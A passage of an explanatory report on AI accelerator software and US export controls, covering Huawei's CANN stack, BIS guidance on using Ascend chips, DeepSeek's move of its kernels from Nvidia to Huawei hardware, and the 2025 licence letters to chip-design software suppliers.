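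Huawei then released the compiler's foundations in 2026. Singh's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* describes an intermediate representation, a form of the program between source code and machine code, taken from Huawei's BiSheng compiler. One layer fuses neighbouring operations independently of the chip. A lower layer assigns work to the cube and vector cores and decides what to store in each on-chip memory. Other languages can compile to it, as Triton does through Huawei's port, Triton-Ascend. A Huawei engineer presented the details on 1 August 2026. The software also supports the new Ascend 950, which lets programmers write some code in the many-threads style used on GPUs.

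Unlike the adapter, much of the operator code in CANN has carried Huawei's own CANN Open Software License, which permits people to use, change and distribute it only to develop software for systems with Huawei's processors. That restriction means the code is not open source by the usual definition. A rival chip maker can read Huawei's matrix-multiplication kernels, but the licence does not let it adapt them for its own chips. The limit hardly matters to Huawei's customers, who are using Ascend chips anyway. They can now find out why a kernel fails and correct it themselves, whereas a user of cuBLAS has to wait for Nvidia.

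Huawei still has most of the influence over the project, but it has set up a structure for outsiders to take part. In October 2026 Shao Lixin, who runs the CANN business, described project committees and special interest groups under the steering committee, including groups for electricity and transport. *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026), an article on the Chinese state-run youth news site 中国青年网, also mentions a free online environment for writing kernels and an AI agent that writes and repairs them. Students can use both without an Ascend chip.

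### How well it works

In September 2026 a Huawei executive said that the CANN community had more than 5,200 monthly active users, that outside developers outnumbered Huawei's own, and that the project was merging over 30,000 lines of code a day. The executive also said that developers had pretrained more than 40 language and multimodal models on Ascend chips, and that no other Chinese platform supported pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. These claims appear in *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026), a brief report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

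Most of the much larger figures in circulation describe Kunpeng, Huawei's line of general-purpose processors. ITPro's *Huawei reiterates its commitment to open source standards at Connect 2026* (2026) includes a community of 7,200 partners and 560 open-source projects in its account of CANN, but Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) attributes those figures, along with a count of 4.16 million developers, to Kunpeng. GMT8 Press had credited Ascend with 4 million developers in February. The 5,200 monthly users are a better guide to how many people work on CANN, though the figure leaves out engineers who only run PyTorch programs on Ascend and never visit the community. GMT8 Press reports that Ascend itself supports more than 50 projects, including PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, a program for running language models.

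Outsiders have confirmed some of this. The trade publication DIGITIMES reported in January 2026 that the Chinese company Z.ai had trained a multimodal model, GLM-Image, on Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (October 2025) observed that Chinese companies were increasingly running open models on domestic chips and had begun to train some on them. But "more than 40 models" could include small ones, and the total does not measure how much help each team needed.

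Some teams have needed a lot of help to use Ascend chips. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* repeats a report that a Huawei researcher blamed CANN for making the chips difficult and unstable to use, and that a Chinese developer compared working on the 910B to a road full of pitfalls. The article also cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Huawei sends teams of engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to port CUDA training code and keep the systems running. The complaints about instability appear to predate the opening of CANN, so they are weak evidence about the software of late 2026. The use of visiting engineers is stronger evidence that adoption is difficult. Huawei can afford to send them to a customer that buys thousands of chips, but not to every university group or start-up, so it has to win over those smaller users with public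 code and documentation.

DeepSeek's release of its own Ascend kernels in September 2026 gives smaller users some tested code to start from. But better kernels will not close the hardware gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030 because Huawei cannot use the most advanced manufacturing.

### The warning of May 2025

BIS had no practical way to keep PyTorch from Huawei, but it had a legal argument against the Ascend chips. On 13 May 2025 it published *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. Under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, a person may not sell, buy, finance, transport, use or "otherwise service" an item if they know that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it or is about to.

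BIS argues that an advanced AI chip designed by a Chinese company is probably subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, because the company probably used American design software or had the chip made on equipment derived from American technology. The designer would then have needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, could also require a licence. Unless BIS granted these licences, it sees a "high probability" that the chip's makers broke the rules, and anyone who then uses the chip risks breaking them too.

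The guidance also gives people the knowledge that the rule requires. Under the EAR, a person "knows" of a violation if they are aware of a high probability of it, and BIS had now told everyone that the probability was high. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum 2025) traces this technique to 2022, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent breach of US controls. After that, a mechanic anywhere who serviced a listed plane could not claim ignorance.

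BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but the presumption applies to any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a company with its headquarters or parent in China or another Country Group D:5 country. BIS did not name the newer Ascend 950. Xu gave that chip's speed as 1 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, which is a TPP of about 8,000, above the threshold of 4,800.

A user can overcome the presumption by confirming with the supplier that the necessary licences exist. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers this possible in theory but difficult in practice. It also notes that the restriction applies to people of any nationality, anywhere, even if their only American connection is the supposed use of American technology in making the chip.

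BIS first said in its press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but almost at once changed this to a warning about the risks of using them. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out the US measure or helped to might be breaking Chinese law. BIS does not appear to have amended the guidance itself since then. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted guidance on general prohibition 10* has a single entry, for the guidance's adoption in May 2025.

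### Reviewing and merging Ascend code

The guidance does not mention PyTorch, torch_npu or any other software. PyTorch's public code is outside the EAR because it is published, and an American may read or download CANN's public code without handling a chip. But the exclusion for published software covers only the code, and General Prohibition 10 restricts what people do to the chip. An American who improves Ascend support in PyTorch therefore has to consider whether writing software for a chip counts as servicing it.

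BIS officials have given a partial answer, though not in writing. According to Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, they told industry groups in 2025 that updating software on a computer with one of these chips would count as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip's use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this broad reading unclear, since a supplier who updates the software arguably does nothing to the chip itself, and urged BIS to publish its interpretation with reasons.

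There are arguments for both readings. The rule covers servicing "in whole or in part", and an AI chip without working kernels is nearly useless, so a kernel update does more for the chip's owner than many repairs would. But a mechanic services a particular aircraft for a particular airline, while a PyTorch maintainer publishes a change to everyone without knowing which machines will run it. If publishing code counted as servicing every chip that could run it, BIS would regain through General Prohibition 10 much of the control that the EAR give up by excluding published software. BIS would also face the free-speech objection that the Bernstein panel accepted for encryption code.

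The risk to an American developer depends on the task. Improving PrivateUse1 is probably the safest, because the same code serves any chip maker that uses the slot, and the developer need not have Ascend in mind. Approving a Huawei engineer's pull request that corrects an Ascend kernel is harder to classify. Huawei's Entity List status is not an obstacle if the review is public, but the merged change will reach users as an update that supports the chip, which is close to what the officials described. Neither the regulations nor the guidance settles whether the officials' view extends to free code that anyone may download.

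Running the code is riskier than reviewing it. A reviewer who logs in to a remote Ascend machine to check whether a kernel gives the right answer is using the chip, and the rule covers "use". The guidance rules out enforcement against people who obtain a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, such as by destructive testing, but checking a software patch does not fit that description well. Developers can easily miss this risk in Huawei's free online environment because they never buy or receive any hardware.

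Automatic testing falls somewhere between the two. PyTorch's developers want outside backends to run the project's standard tests. *Testing in PrivateUse1 for out-of-tree PyTorch Backends* explains that these tests can compare an accelerator's results with an ordinary processor's for a wide range of inputs. Under one proposal, opening or merging a change in PyTorch would trigger such tests on the chip makers' machines. An American who submits a change to an unrelated part of PyTorch could then set off a computation on an Ascend chip in China without asking for it. That person hardly seems to be the chip's user, but the rules do not define the term for a case like this. An organisation that knowingly set up the connection to the Ascend chip would have a weaker defence.

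An American company paid to keep a customer's Ascend cluster running would be in a much worse legal position than any of these volunteers, because it would know the customer and the chips, and its contract would be for service in the ordinary sense. Separate rules on Americans' "support" for AI training, which BIS explained the same day, could also apply if the company knew that a Chinese customer's model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

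Developers outside the United States face the same uncertainty, since BIS addressed its warning to people "in the United States and abroad". A German maintainer has less reason to expect prosecution than an American one, but may work for a company that cannot risk losing its American suppliers.

So far the warning does not seem to have kept the PyTorch project away from Ascend. Sixteen months after BIS issued it, the PyTorch Foundation held a conference in Shanghai with a Huawei keynote on Ascend and PyTorch. At Huawei's conference later that month, according to ITPro, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, praised the company's contributions from the stage. These appearances show that the organisations consider public collaboration an acceptable risk, but not that BIS agrees. An individual maintainer could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but would have to describe the work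 in detail to the agency that might later object to it.

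## DeepSeek: moving one laboratory's code from Nvidia to Huawei

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In December 2024 it released a model whose training code was so closely tailored to one Nvidia chip that the fastest parts could run on no other. By September 2026 it had published counterparts of its main libraries for Huawei's Ascend 950. US export rules influenced this work by limiting the chips DeepSeek could buy, but they did little to limit its software, some of which was developed with help from Nvidia engineers.

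### How V3 made up for a slower connection

DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, designed to comply with the US chip rules of October 2022. Nvidia could sell it in China until BIS tightened the rules a year later. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Nvidia had cut the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

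V3 needed that bandwidth because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each of these layers has 256 experts, of which a token uses eight, plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so a token's data had to travel to the GPUs holding its experts and back. This traffic would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

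DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two pieces of work so that the GPU calculates for one while it sends and receives data for the other. DeepSeek also routed data to suit the H800, whose NVLink connections carry about 3.2 times as much per second as InfiniBand, the network between DeepSeek's servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server it needs, and NVLink passes it on to the GPUs inside. DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers. Under these limits, a token could reach about 13 experts (4 × 3.2) in the same communication time, more than the eight it uses.

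DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for this traffic. They occupy 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that contain its Tensor Cores, and leave the other 112 for arithmetic. Within those 20, some warps send data over InfiniBand, others forward it from InfiniBand to NVLink, and others receive it. All 132 units share a cache, so heavy use of it by these kernels would slow the arithmetic. DeepSeek therefore used custom PTX instructions, which greatly reduced the kernels' use of the cache.

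DeepSeek also worked around another weakness of the chip, in matrix multiplication. It did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory, but found that the H800's Tensor Cores kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the products. In a test that summed 4,096 products for each entry of the result, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore move the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary cores after every 128 products and add the partial sums together there with 32-bit numbers.

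### Why PTX tied DeepSeek to Nvidia

When DeepSeek wrote PTX code, it bypassed only the CUDA language and moved closer to the hardware. PTX is part of CUDA and still passes through Nvidia's closed translator. Some news reports in early 2025 described the code as a way of bypassing CUDA, and a few readers wrongly concluded that DeepSeek no longer needed Nvidia.

That made the code harder to move than an ordinary CUDA program. AMD's HIP does not accept handwritten PTX, so a conversion tool could not translate these parts. Even a perfect translation would carry over choices that made sense only on the H800. DeepSeek set aside 20 multiprocessors because that was enough to use the full bandwidth of the H800's connections, and it moved the sums every 128 elements because of a flaw in its Tensor Cores. An engineer porting the kernels to an Ascend chip would have to work out new values or drop the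 tricks.

In February 2025 DeepSeek published two libraries from this work, both for Nvidia GPUs. DeepEP handles the communication between experts, and DeepGEMM handles the matrix multiplications. Anyone, including engineers at Huawei and American laboratories, could now read how DeepSeek had worked around the H800's limits.

### What Nvidia's engineers did, and whether a rule covered it

Nvidia had helped with some of this. On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a US House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about records that Nvidia had given the committee. The letter (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026) quotes the records as describing an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia's staff noted internally that V3's full training took only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 GPUs.

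Moolenaar argued that Nvidia had undermined the purpose of the chip controls by helping DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from weakened chips. The letter also reports that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation units have since begun to use DeepSeek's models. The quoted passages do not identify which kernels Nvidia's engineers worked on, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from their work.

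Moolenaar quotes Nvidia's explanation that it worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products. Nvidia usually makes the same case for spreading CUDA. According to the records, Nvidia also benefited by using DeepSeek's R1 model to generate kernels for its GPUs automatically. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had responded to the military charge on CNN in July 2025, saying that China's armed forces would not rely on American technology because Washington could cut it off at any time. Moolenaar cites the interview as an example of blindness to how closely Chinese companies and the military work together.

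Nvidia's help probably needed no licence. Advice on making a program run faster on a finished H800 is know-how for using a chip, and the control list does not cover that kind of know-how for the most powerful AI machines. Sharing unpublished details of how to design or make the chip would probably have needed one, and the word "hardware" in Nvidia's records leaves open whether it shared any.

The recipient did not trigger a licence requirement either. Moolenaar accepts that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist when Nvidia worked with it, and that there was no public indication that it was a military contractor. If BIS had put DeepSeek on the Entity List, Nvidia would have needed a licence even to give it ordinary unpublished advice, as it would for Huawei. The rules on military uses mostly depend on what the exporter knows. General Prohibition 10, which BIS later invoked against Ascend chips,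 could apply to engineers who helped run GPUs they knew were smuggled. Moolenaar does not accuse Nvidia of that, or of breaking any other rule.

In the letter, Moolenaar instead asked the Commerce Department to clarify the ban on military use of the H200 and to write rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. A control on technical help would be easier to enforce than one on downloads, but the government would have to name customers before they became a concern, and it had not done so in this case.

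### V3.2-Exp: two sets of kernels, from two companies

In September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with a new form of attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and this required new kernels. On the model's page, DeepSeek offered CUDA kernels for speed and TileLang kernels for readability and research. Huawei's CANN team, not DeepSeek, published the instructions and custom operators for running the model on Ascend chips with CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025). Two other Chinese chip makers, Cambricon and Hygon, also announced support for the model.

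The same model was much harder to run on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's model page gives a launch command for a single server with eight GPUs such as Nvidia's H200. According to a guide in GitCode's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, the Huawei setup needs at least 32 Ascend 910B cards in two servers, with matching versions of CANN, PyTorch and torch_npu. The user also has to compile the custom operators and run five tests.

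Part of the difference comes from number formats. The Ascend guide uses a copy of the model in 16-bit numbers, which take twice as much memory as the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used to train most of V3. In 16-bit form, the model's parameters alone, about 671 billion of them, take up roughly 1.3 terabytes. The older Ascend chips were also slower than Nvidia's. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* cites a report that DeepSeek's research put the Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100's performance in running models.

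### How TileLang works

TileLang became central to DeepSeek's move. A group centred on Peking University had developed it and made it public in January 2025, though many reports in 2026 treated it as new or as DeepSeek's own invention. *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) described the compiler that April. Some of the compiler's creators worked at Microsoft Research in Beijing and one at Imperial College London. It builds on TVM, an open-source project that began at the University of Washington. The EAR do not cover any of this code because it is published, even though an American company's staff helped to write it.

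A TileLang program is a Python function that describes how blocks of numbers, called tiles, move through a chip. The paper's main example multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 1,024 rows and columns. It divides the result, C, into 8 × 8 = 64 tiles of 128 × 128 numbers and gives each to a separate group of threads. Each group then computes

C tile = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + A₃₂B₃₂

where each Aₖ is a piece of A with 128 rows and 32 columns, and each Bₖ is a piece of B with 32 rows and 128 columns. The programmer reserves fast on-chip memory for one piece of A and one of B, or 4,096 numbers each, and registers for the running total. The body of the loop has three lines: `T.copy` for the piece of A, `T.copy` for the piece of B, and `T.gemm` to multiply them and add the result to the total. A last `T.copy` writes the finished tile back to main memory.

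TileLang's compiler determines how the chip carries this out, so the program does not have to specify it. The compiler chooses which thread handles which numbers, how to arrange them in memory, which instructions to use and how to load the next tiles while multiplying the current ones. It starts with the matrix multiplication, which has the strictest requirements, and fits the other steps around it.

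The choice of instructions alone can greatly change a chip's speed. Wang and colleagues give three ways of doing the same 8-bit arithmetic on an Nvidia RTX 3090. The simplest reaches 17.8 trillion operations per second, a grouped version reaches 71.2 trillion, and the Tensor Cores reach 284 trillion. A compiler that used the simplest instruction could produce correct code that ran at one-sixteenth of the Tensor Cores' speed.

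To support several chips, the compiler first turns the program into an intermediate form, then generates CUDA code for Nvidia or HIP code for AMD, depending on a target name that the programmer sets. `T.gemm` becomes a call to CUTLASS on Nvidia chips, and a call to AMD's library or handwritten HIP on AMD chips. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, the compiler also assigns some threads to load data and others to multiply. DeepSeek's engineers had used a version of this technique in V3's communication kernels, where they divided up the warps by hand.

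The same source code may not run equally fast on both companies' chips. A tile size that suits an H100 may use an Ascend chip inefficiently, because the Ascend's cube cores multiply in 16 × 16 × 16 blocks. TileLang also lets an expert insert PTX directly into a kernel, which ties that kernel to Nvidia again. In their own tests on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Wang and colleagues found that TileLang matched and sometimes beat the chip makers' libraries, but those tests did not include Huawei's chips.

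### V4 on its release day

DeepSeek released a preview of its next main model, V4, in April 2026. Before the release, it gave V4 to Chinese chip makers for performance testing but not to American ones, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. This reversed the usual order. When V3 and R1 came out, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day.

The most detailed public measurements come from SemiAnalysis. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, ran V4 Pro, the larger of the two versions, on Nvidia and AMD GPUs from its release until early June. On each date they used the open-source software and instructions then available, even if these worked badly. They plotted each chip's total output against the speed an individual user would see.

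Nvidia's GPUs ran V4 Pro immediately through vLLM and SGLang, a similar open-source program, even though Nvidia reportedly had no early access to the model. Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, had a bug. One kernel was written for models whose internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro's have 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the program produced wrong text without reporting an error. SemiAnalysis wrote the fix.

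AMD's MI355X could run the model on the first day but gave each user only one or two words or word fragments per second, slower than reading speed. By day 26 AMD's engineers had raised its output more than a hundredfold. Almost all the gain came from replacing PyTorch's generic fallback code with dedicated kernels, some written in Triton and TileLang.

At some settings the MI355X overtook Nvidia's older H200, but Nvidia's newest systems stayed ahead. A rack of 72 GB300 GPUs, all connected by NVLink, could produce a million output tokens for $0.156 at 50 tokens per second per user, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Nvidia's GPUs also got faster over these weeks, partly through DeepSeek's own kernels. An improved DeepGEMM kernel for mixture-of-experts layers roughly tripled the speed of Nvidia's B300 in under a week. DeepSeek calculated that the kernel's design could make those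 layers up to 1.92 times as fast by running the communication during the arithmetic, which implies that the plain version spent about 48% of its time (1 − 1/1.92) on communication.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT also worked on the first day. It has faster memory for generating answers and for training, while the cheaper 950PR is suited to reading prompts. Shan and colleagues found that, apart from Nvidia's software, only CANN had working support at release. DeepSeek has served part of its paid service from Huawei chips since then.

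The analysis of the 950DT examined how the work was organised. It used a recording of the smaller V4-Flash running on 16 processes, in which calculations and communication overlapped much as they do on Nvidia GPUs. It did not compare the chip's performance with that of an Nvidia chip, and SemiAnalysis planned a separate comparison with the H200 and B200 under identical conditions. Huawei's published figures also need careful interpretation. Because V4 can guess several tokens ahead and keep the correct ones, Huawei reports the time per step, and users have to estimate how many tokens each step will produce with their own text.

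### The Ascend libraries of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP and added native support for the Ascend 950 to TileLang. DeepSeek said it had Huawei's full support during development, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. TileLang already had adapters for older Ascend chips, but the new version generates Ascend 950 code itself and automatically schedules and synchronises the work.

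The release makes code portable in two ways. A kernel written in TileLang can keep most of its source code while the compiler produces different code for each chip. DeepGEMM-Ascend is a separate library, but it keeps the Nvidia library's function names so that programs can call it the same way. DeepSeek wrote it for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so on the 950 a laboratory can avoid making a larger 16-bit copy of the model, which the 910B guide required for V3.2-Exp.

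| Code | Main author | Chips | To move it to another company's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's communication kernels with custom PTX | DeepSeek | Nvidia, tuned for the H800 | Engineers redesign and rewrite them |
| V3.2-Exp operators for CANN | Huawei | Ascend; the GitCode guide asks for at least 32 of the 910B | Engineers rewrite them |
| DeepGEMM and DeepEP | DeepSeek | Nvidia | Use the Ascend libraries, on the 950 |
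| DeepGEMM-Ascend and DeepEP-Ascend | DeepSeek, with Huawei's support | Ascend 950 | Use the Nvidia libraries |
| Kernels in TileLang | Peking University group for the language; anyone for the kernels | Nvidia, AMD, Ascend | Recompile, then adjust the tile sizes and any inserted PTX |

The hardware had also changed in a way DeepSeek wanted. In the V3 report, DeepSeek complained that using 20 multiprocessors for traffic left their Tensor Cores idle, and it asked chip makers to build a separate unit for communication. The Ascend 950 has such a unit, which, according to Shan and colleagues, moves data between chips and sums it without occupying the cores that do the arithmetic. A port of V3's communication kernels can therefore leave out much of what the PTX code did. Huawei need not have taken the idea from DeepSeek, since Google's and Amazon's chips have similar units.

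DeepSeek and Huawei tuned the libraries together on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips. Tom's Hardware gives no speeds for it, so its report doesn't show how the system compares with 128 Nvidia GPUs.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a single 950PR with 28 cube cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. In one test, each memory read depended on the result of the previous one, which measures delay rather than bandwidth. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 tasks running at once, 182 with 56 tasks, and 391 with 64. The chip has 56 vector cores, two for each cube core, so eight of the 64 tasks had to wait for a second round.

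Huawei warns programmers about this effect in its guide to Triton, but the test also shows a problem for portable code. Huawei sells several variants of the 950 with different numbers of working cores, because many of the chips it makes fall short of the full design. A kernel that launches 56 tasks suits this variant but not others. A compiler that reads the chip's core count can adjust the number of tasks, but a constant in handwritten code stays the same.

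### Training on Ascend, and the traces of Blackwell

Moving a finished model to different chips is easier than moving the training process, which needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks and a backward-pass kernel for every calculation. Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash. Neither Huawei nor DeepSeek appears to have made that claim about V4 Pro.

A senior Trump administration official had given a different account in February 2026, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which American companies may not ship to China without a licence. The official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of this before release.

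Technical evidence came in November from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, in which Will DePue examined the published weights. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch divides this job among the chip's multiprocessors, and the number of multiprocessors determines where each value lands. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

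Training changes most of these values but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced the unchanged values. V3's values matched a layout for 132 multiprocessors, the number in the H800 and its relatives. V4-Flash's matched 148, the number in Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300, and V4 Pro's matched 152, the number in the GB200 and GB300.

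DePue then tested the result on real chips. An H100 reproduced V3's surviving values, and a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash exactly. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. The method's results also matched the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware had been disclosed. An AMD chip with some of its units switched off can match the 148 or 152 layout, but DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash.

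This is strong evidence that DeepSeek started both V4 models on Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence about the rest of the training, since a laboratory could create the starting values on one machine and train on others. Huawei's claim about V4-Flash can therefore also be true. The weights also do not show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* noted that, as far as it could tell, Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad when the study appeared.

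DePue also estimated how many chips each model needed. The calculation multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens and by six, then divides by 35% of the chip's peak speed. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an H800, it gives about 2.6 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.788 million DeepSeek reported. DePue's best estimate is 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell GPUs for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4 Pro. Both estimates assume that the chips that created the starting values also did all the training. If Huawei's chips did some of the training, the figure for V4-Flash would be lower.

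Other Chinese laboratories seem to divide the work in a similar way. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concluded from job advertisements that Chinese AI companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) reviewed the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its model-sharing site and found that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only notable laboratory whose disclosures recorded training on Ascend. Most developers disclose little about their hardware, so the real number of laboratories training on Ascend is probably higher.

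Few laboratories could therefore use the Ascend libraries for large-scale training when DeepSeek released them. The libraries also target only the Ascend 950, not the older 910 chips that many Chinese companies already own. Because only DeepSeek and Huawei have tuned the code on a large system, it may still need a lot of work elsewhere.

Shan and Patel nevertheless expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software and chips by 2028, or even 2027. They argue that each company has what the other lacks, since Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it wants. Huawei expects its systems to be in wide use for training in 2027. DePue's method is one way to check whether Shan and Patel are right, as long as DeepSeek keeps publishing its weights. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on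 specialised AI chips rather than GPUs, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the model.

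## Chip-design software in 2025: a software cut-off that took effect

In May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed a licence to serve customers in China. The suppliers could still withhold this software, and within days they were blocking downloads, new orders and technical support. BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July. In October President Trump threatened much wider controls on "any and all critical software", but his administration never defined the phrase or issued a rule.

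### What chip-design software does

An advanced chip can hold tens of billions of transistors, so engineers design it with electronic design automation (EDA) software. They first describe the chip's intended behavior in a language that resembles a programming language. Synthesis tools turn this description into a simplified network of logic gates, and verification tools check that the network behaves as intended. Placement and routing tools then set the position of each gate and the paths of the wires between gates.

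The last steps prepare the design for a particular factory. Programs such as Siemens's Calibre check the layout against the factory's rules, such as how close two wires may be. Other tools correct for distortion from the light that prints the pattern on the silicon, which rounds corners and thins fine lines. According to Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente*, this software changes the drawing in advance so that the printed shape comes out as the designer intended.

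A factory sends designers its design rules and transistor models in a package called a process design kit. It revises the kit as its manufacturing improves, and the EDA companies update their tools to match. A tool that is two years out of date may still work for an older process but be useless for the newest one.

Factories share their most advanced kits only under confidentiality agreements, which makes it hard to develop open-source tools for them. The open programs Yosys and OpenROAD can together turn a design's description into a finished layout. Engineers have used OpenROAD on processes down to about 12 nanometres, several generations behind the 2- and 3-nanometre processes of the best factories.

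Three companies supply most commercial chip-design tools. Synopsys had 32% of the world market in 2021, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA 13%, according to estimates in Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. Siemens is German, but its EDA business is largely American. US rules reach all three because they develop their tools at least partly in the United States, according to heise online's *Siemens & Co. may offer EDA tools in China again*.

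Customers rent these tools, often for about three years at a time. A licence server on the customer's network reads a key file that lists the tools, the number of people who may use them at once and an expiry date. After that date the tools will not start. To cut a customer off, the supplier only has to stop issuing new keys.

### The letters of May 2025

BIS imposed the requirement by letter, without publishing a rule. In a regulatory filing quoted by TipRanks, Cadence disclosed that BIS had told it on 23 May that it needed a licence to supply EDA software and technology under ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991. The requirement applied if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" that the items would be put to military use. Siemens also received its letter on 23 May. Synopsys received one on 29 May, after announcing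 its quarterly results, and suspended its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025).

The letters let BIS restrict chip-design software without writing a new definition of it. They used two existing entries, 3D991 and 3E991, which normally require no licence for China. The regulations also allow BIS to impose a licence requirement on a company by informing it directly of a military risk, so BIS only had to decide which companies to write to. An earlier control, from August 2022, covered only software for designing chips with the newest type of transistor, known as gate-all-around. The 2025 letters covered much more ordinary tools.

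Trade was probably a bigger reason for the ban than military concerns. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to China's slow approval of rare-earth exports, which Washington thought broke the spirit of a trade agreement reached in Geneva. Rare earths are metals used in magnets for cars and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. US and Chinese negotiators met in London in June, but the ban stayed in place until BIS lifted it on 2 July. The US government also withdrew a licence requirement on exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, at that time, according to Reuters' *Siemens says US has lifted chip software curbs on China* (2025). Nothing about the military use of chip-design software had publicly changed while the ban was in force.

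### What stopped and what kept working

Chinese customers began losing access before the software companies had fully worked out what BIS required. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) quotes a source at a Chinese chip designer who could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre on 29 May, although Synopsys's software was still available. The next day Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales, deliveries and new orders. It also shut Chinese customers out of its support portal, SolvNetPlus, according to an internal letter reported in the Taipei Times (2025). The order covered every customer in China, including the local staff of foreign companies.

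*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), issued on 4 June by the head of Siemens's software business, confirmed that the company had restricted access to everything under the two ECCNs. By mid-June, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), Synopsys was again selling some hardware and ready-made circuit designs and had partly reopened the portal. It still could not sell its main EDA tools or take on new customers.

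On 2 July BIS told Synopsys that it had rescinded the restrictions "effective immediately". Siemens restored full access by the following day. The ban lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys.

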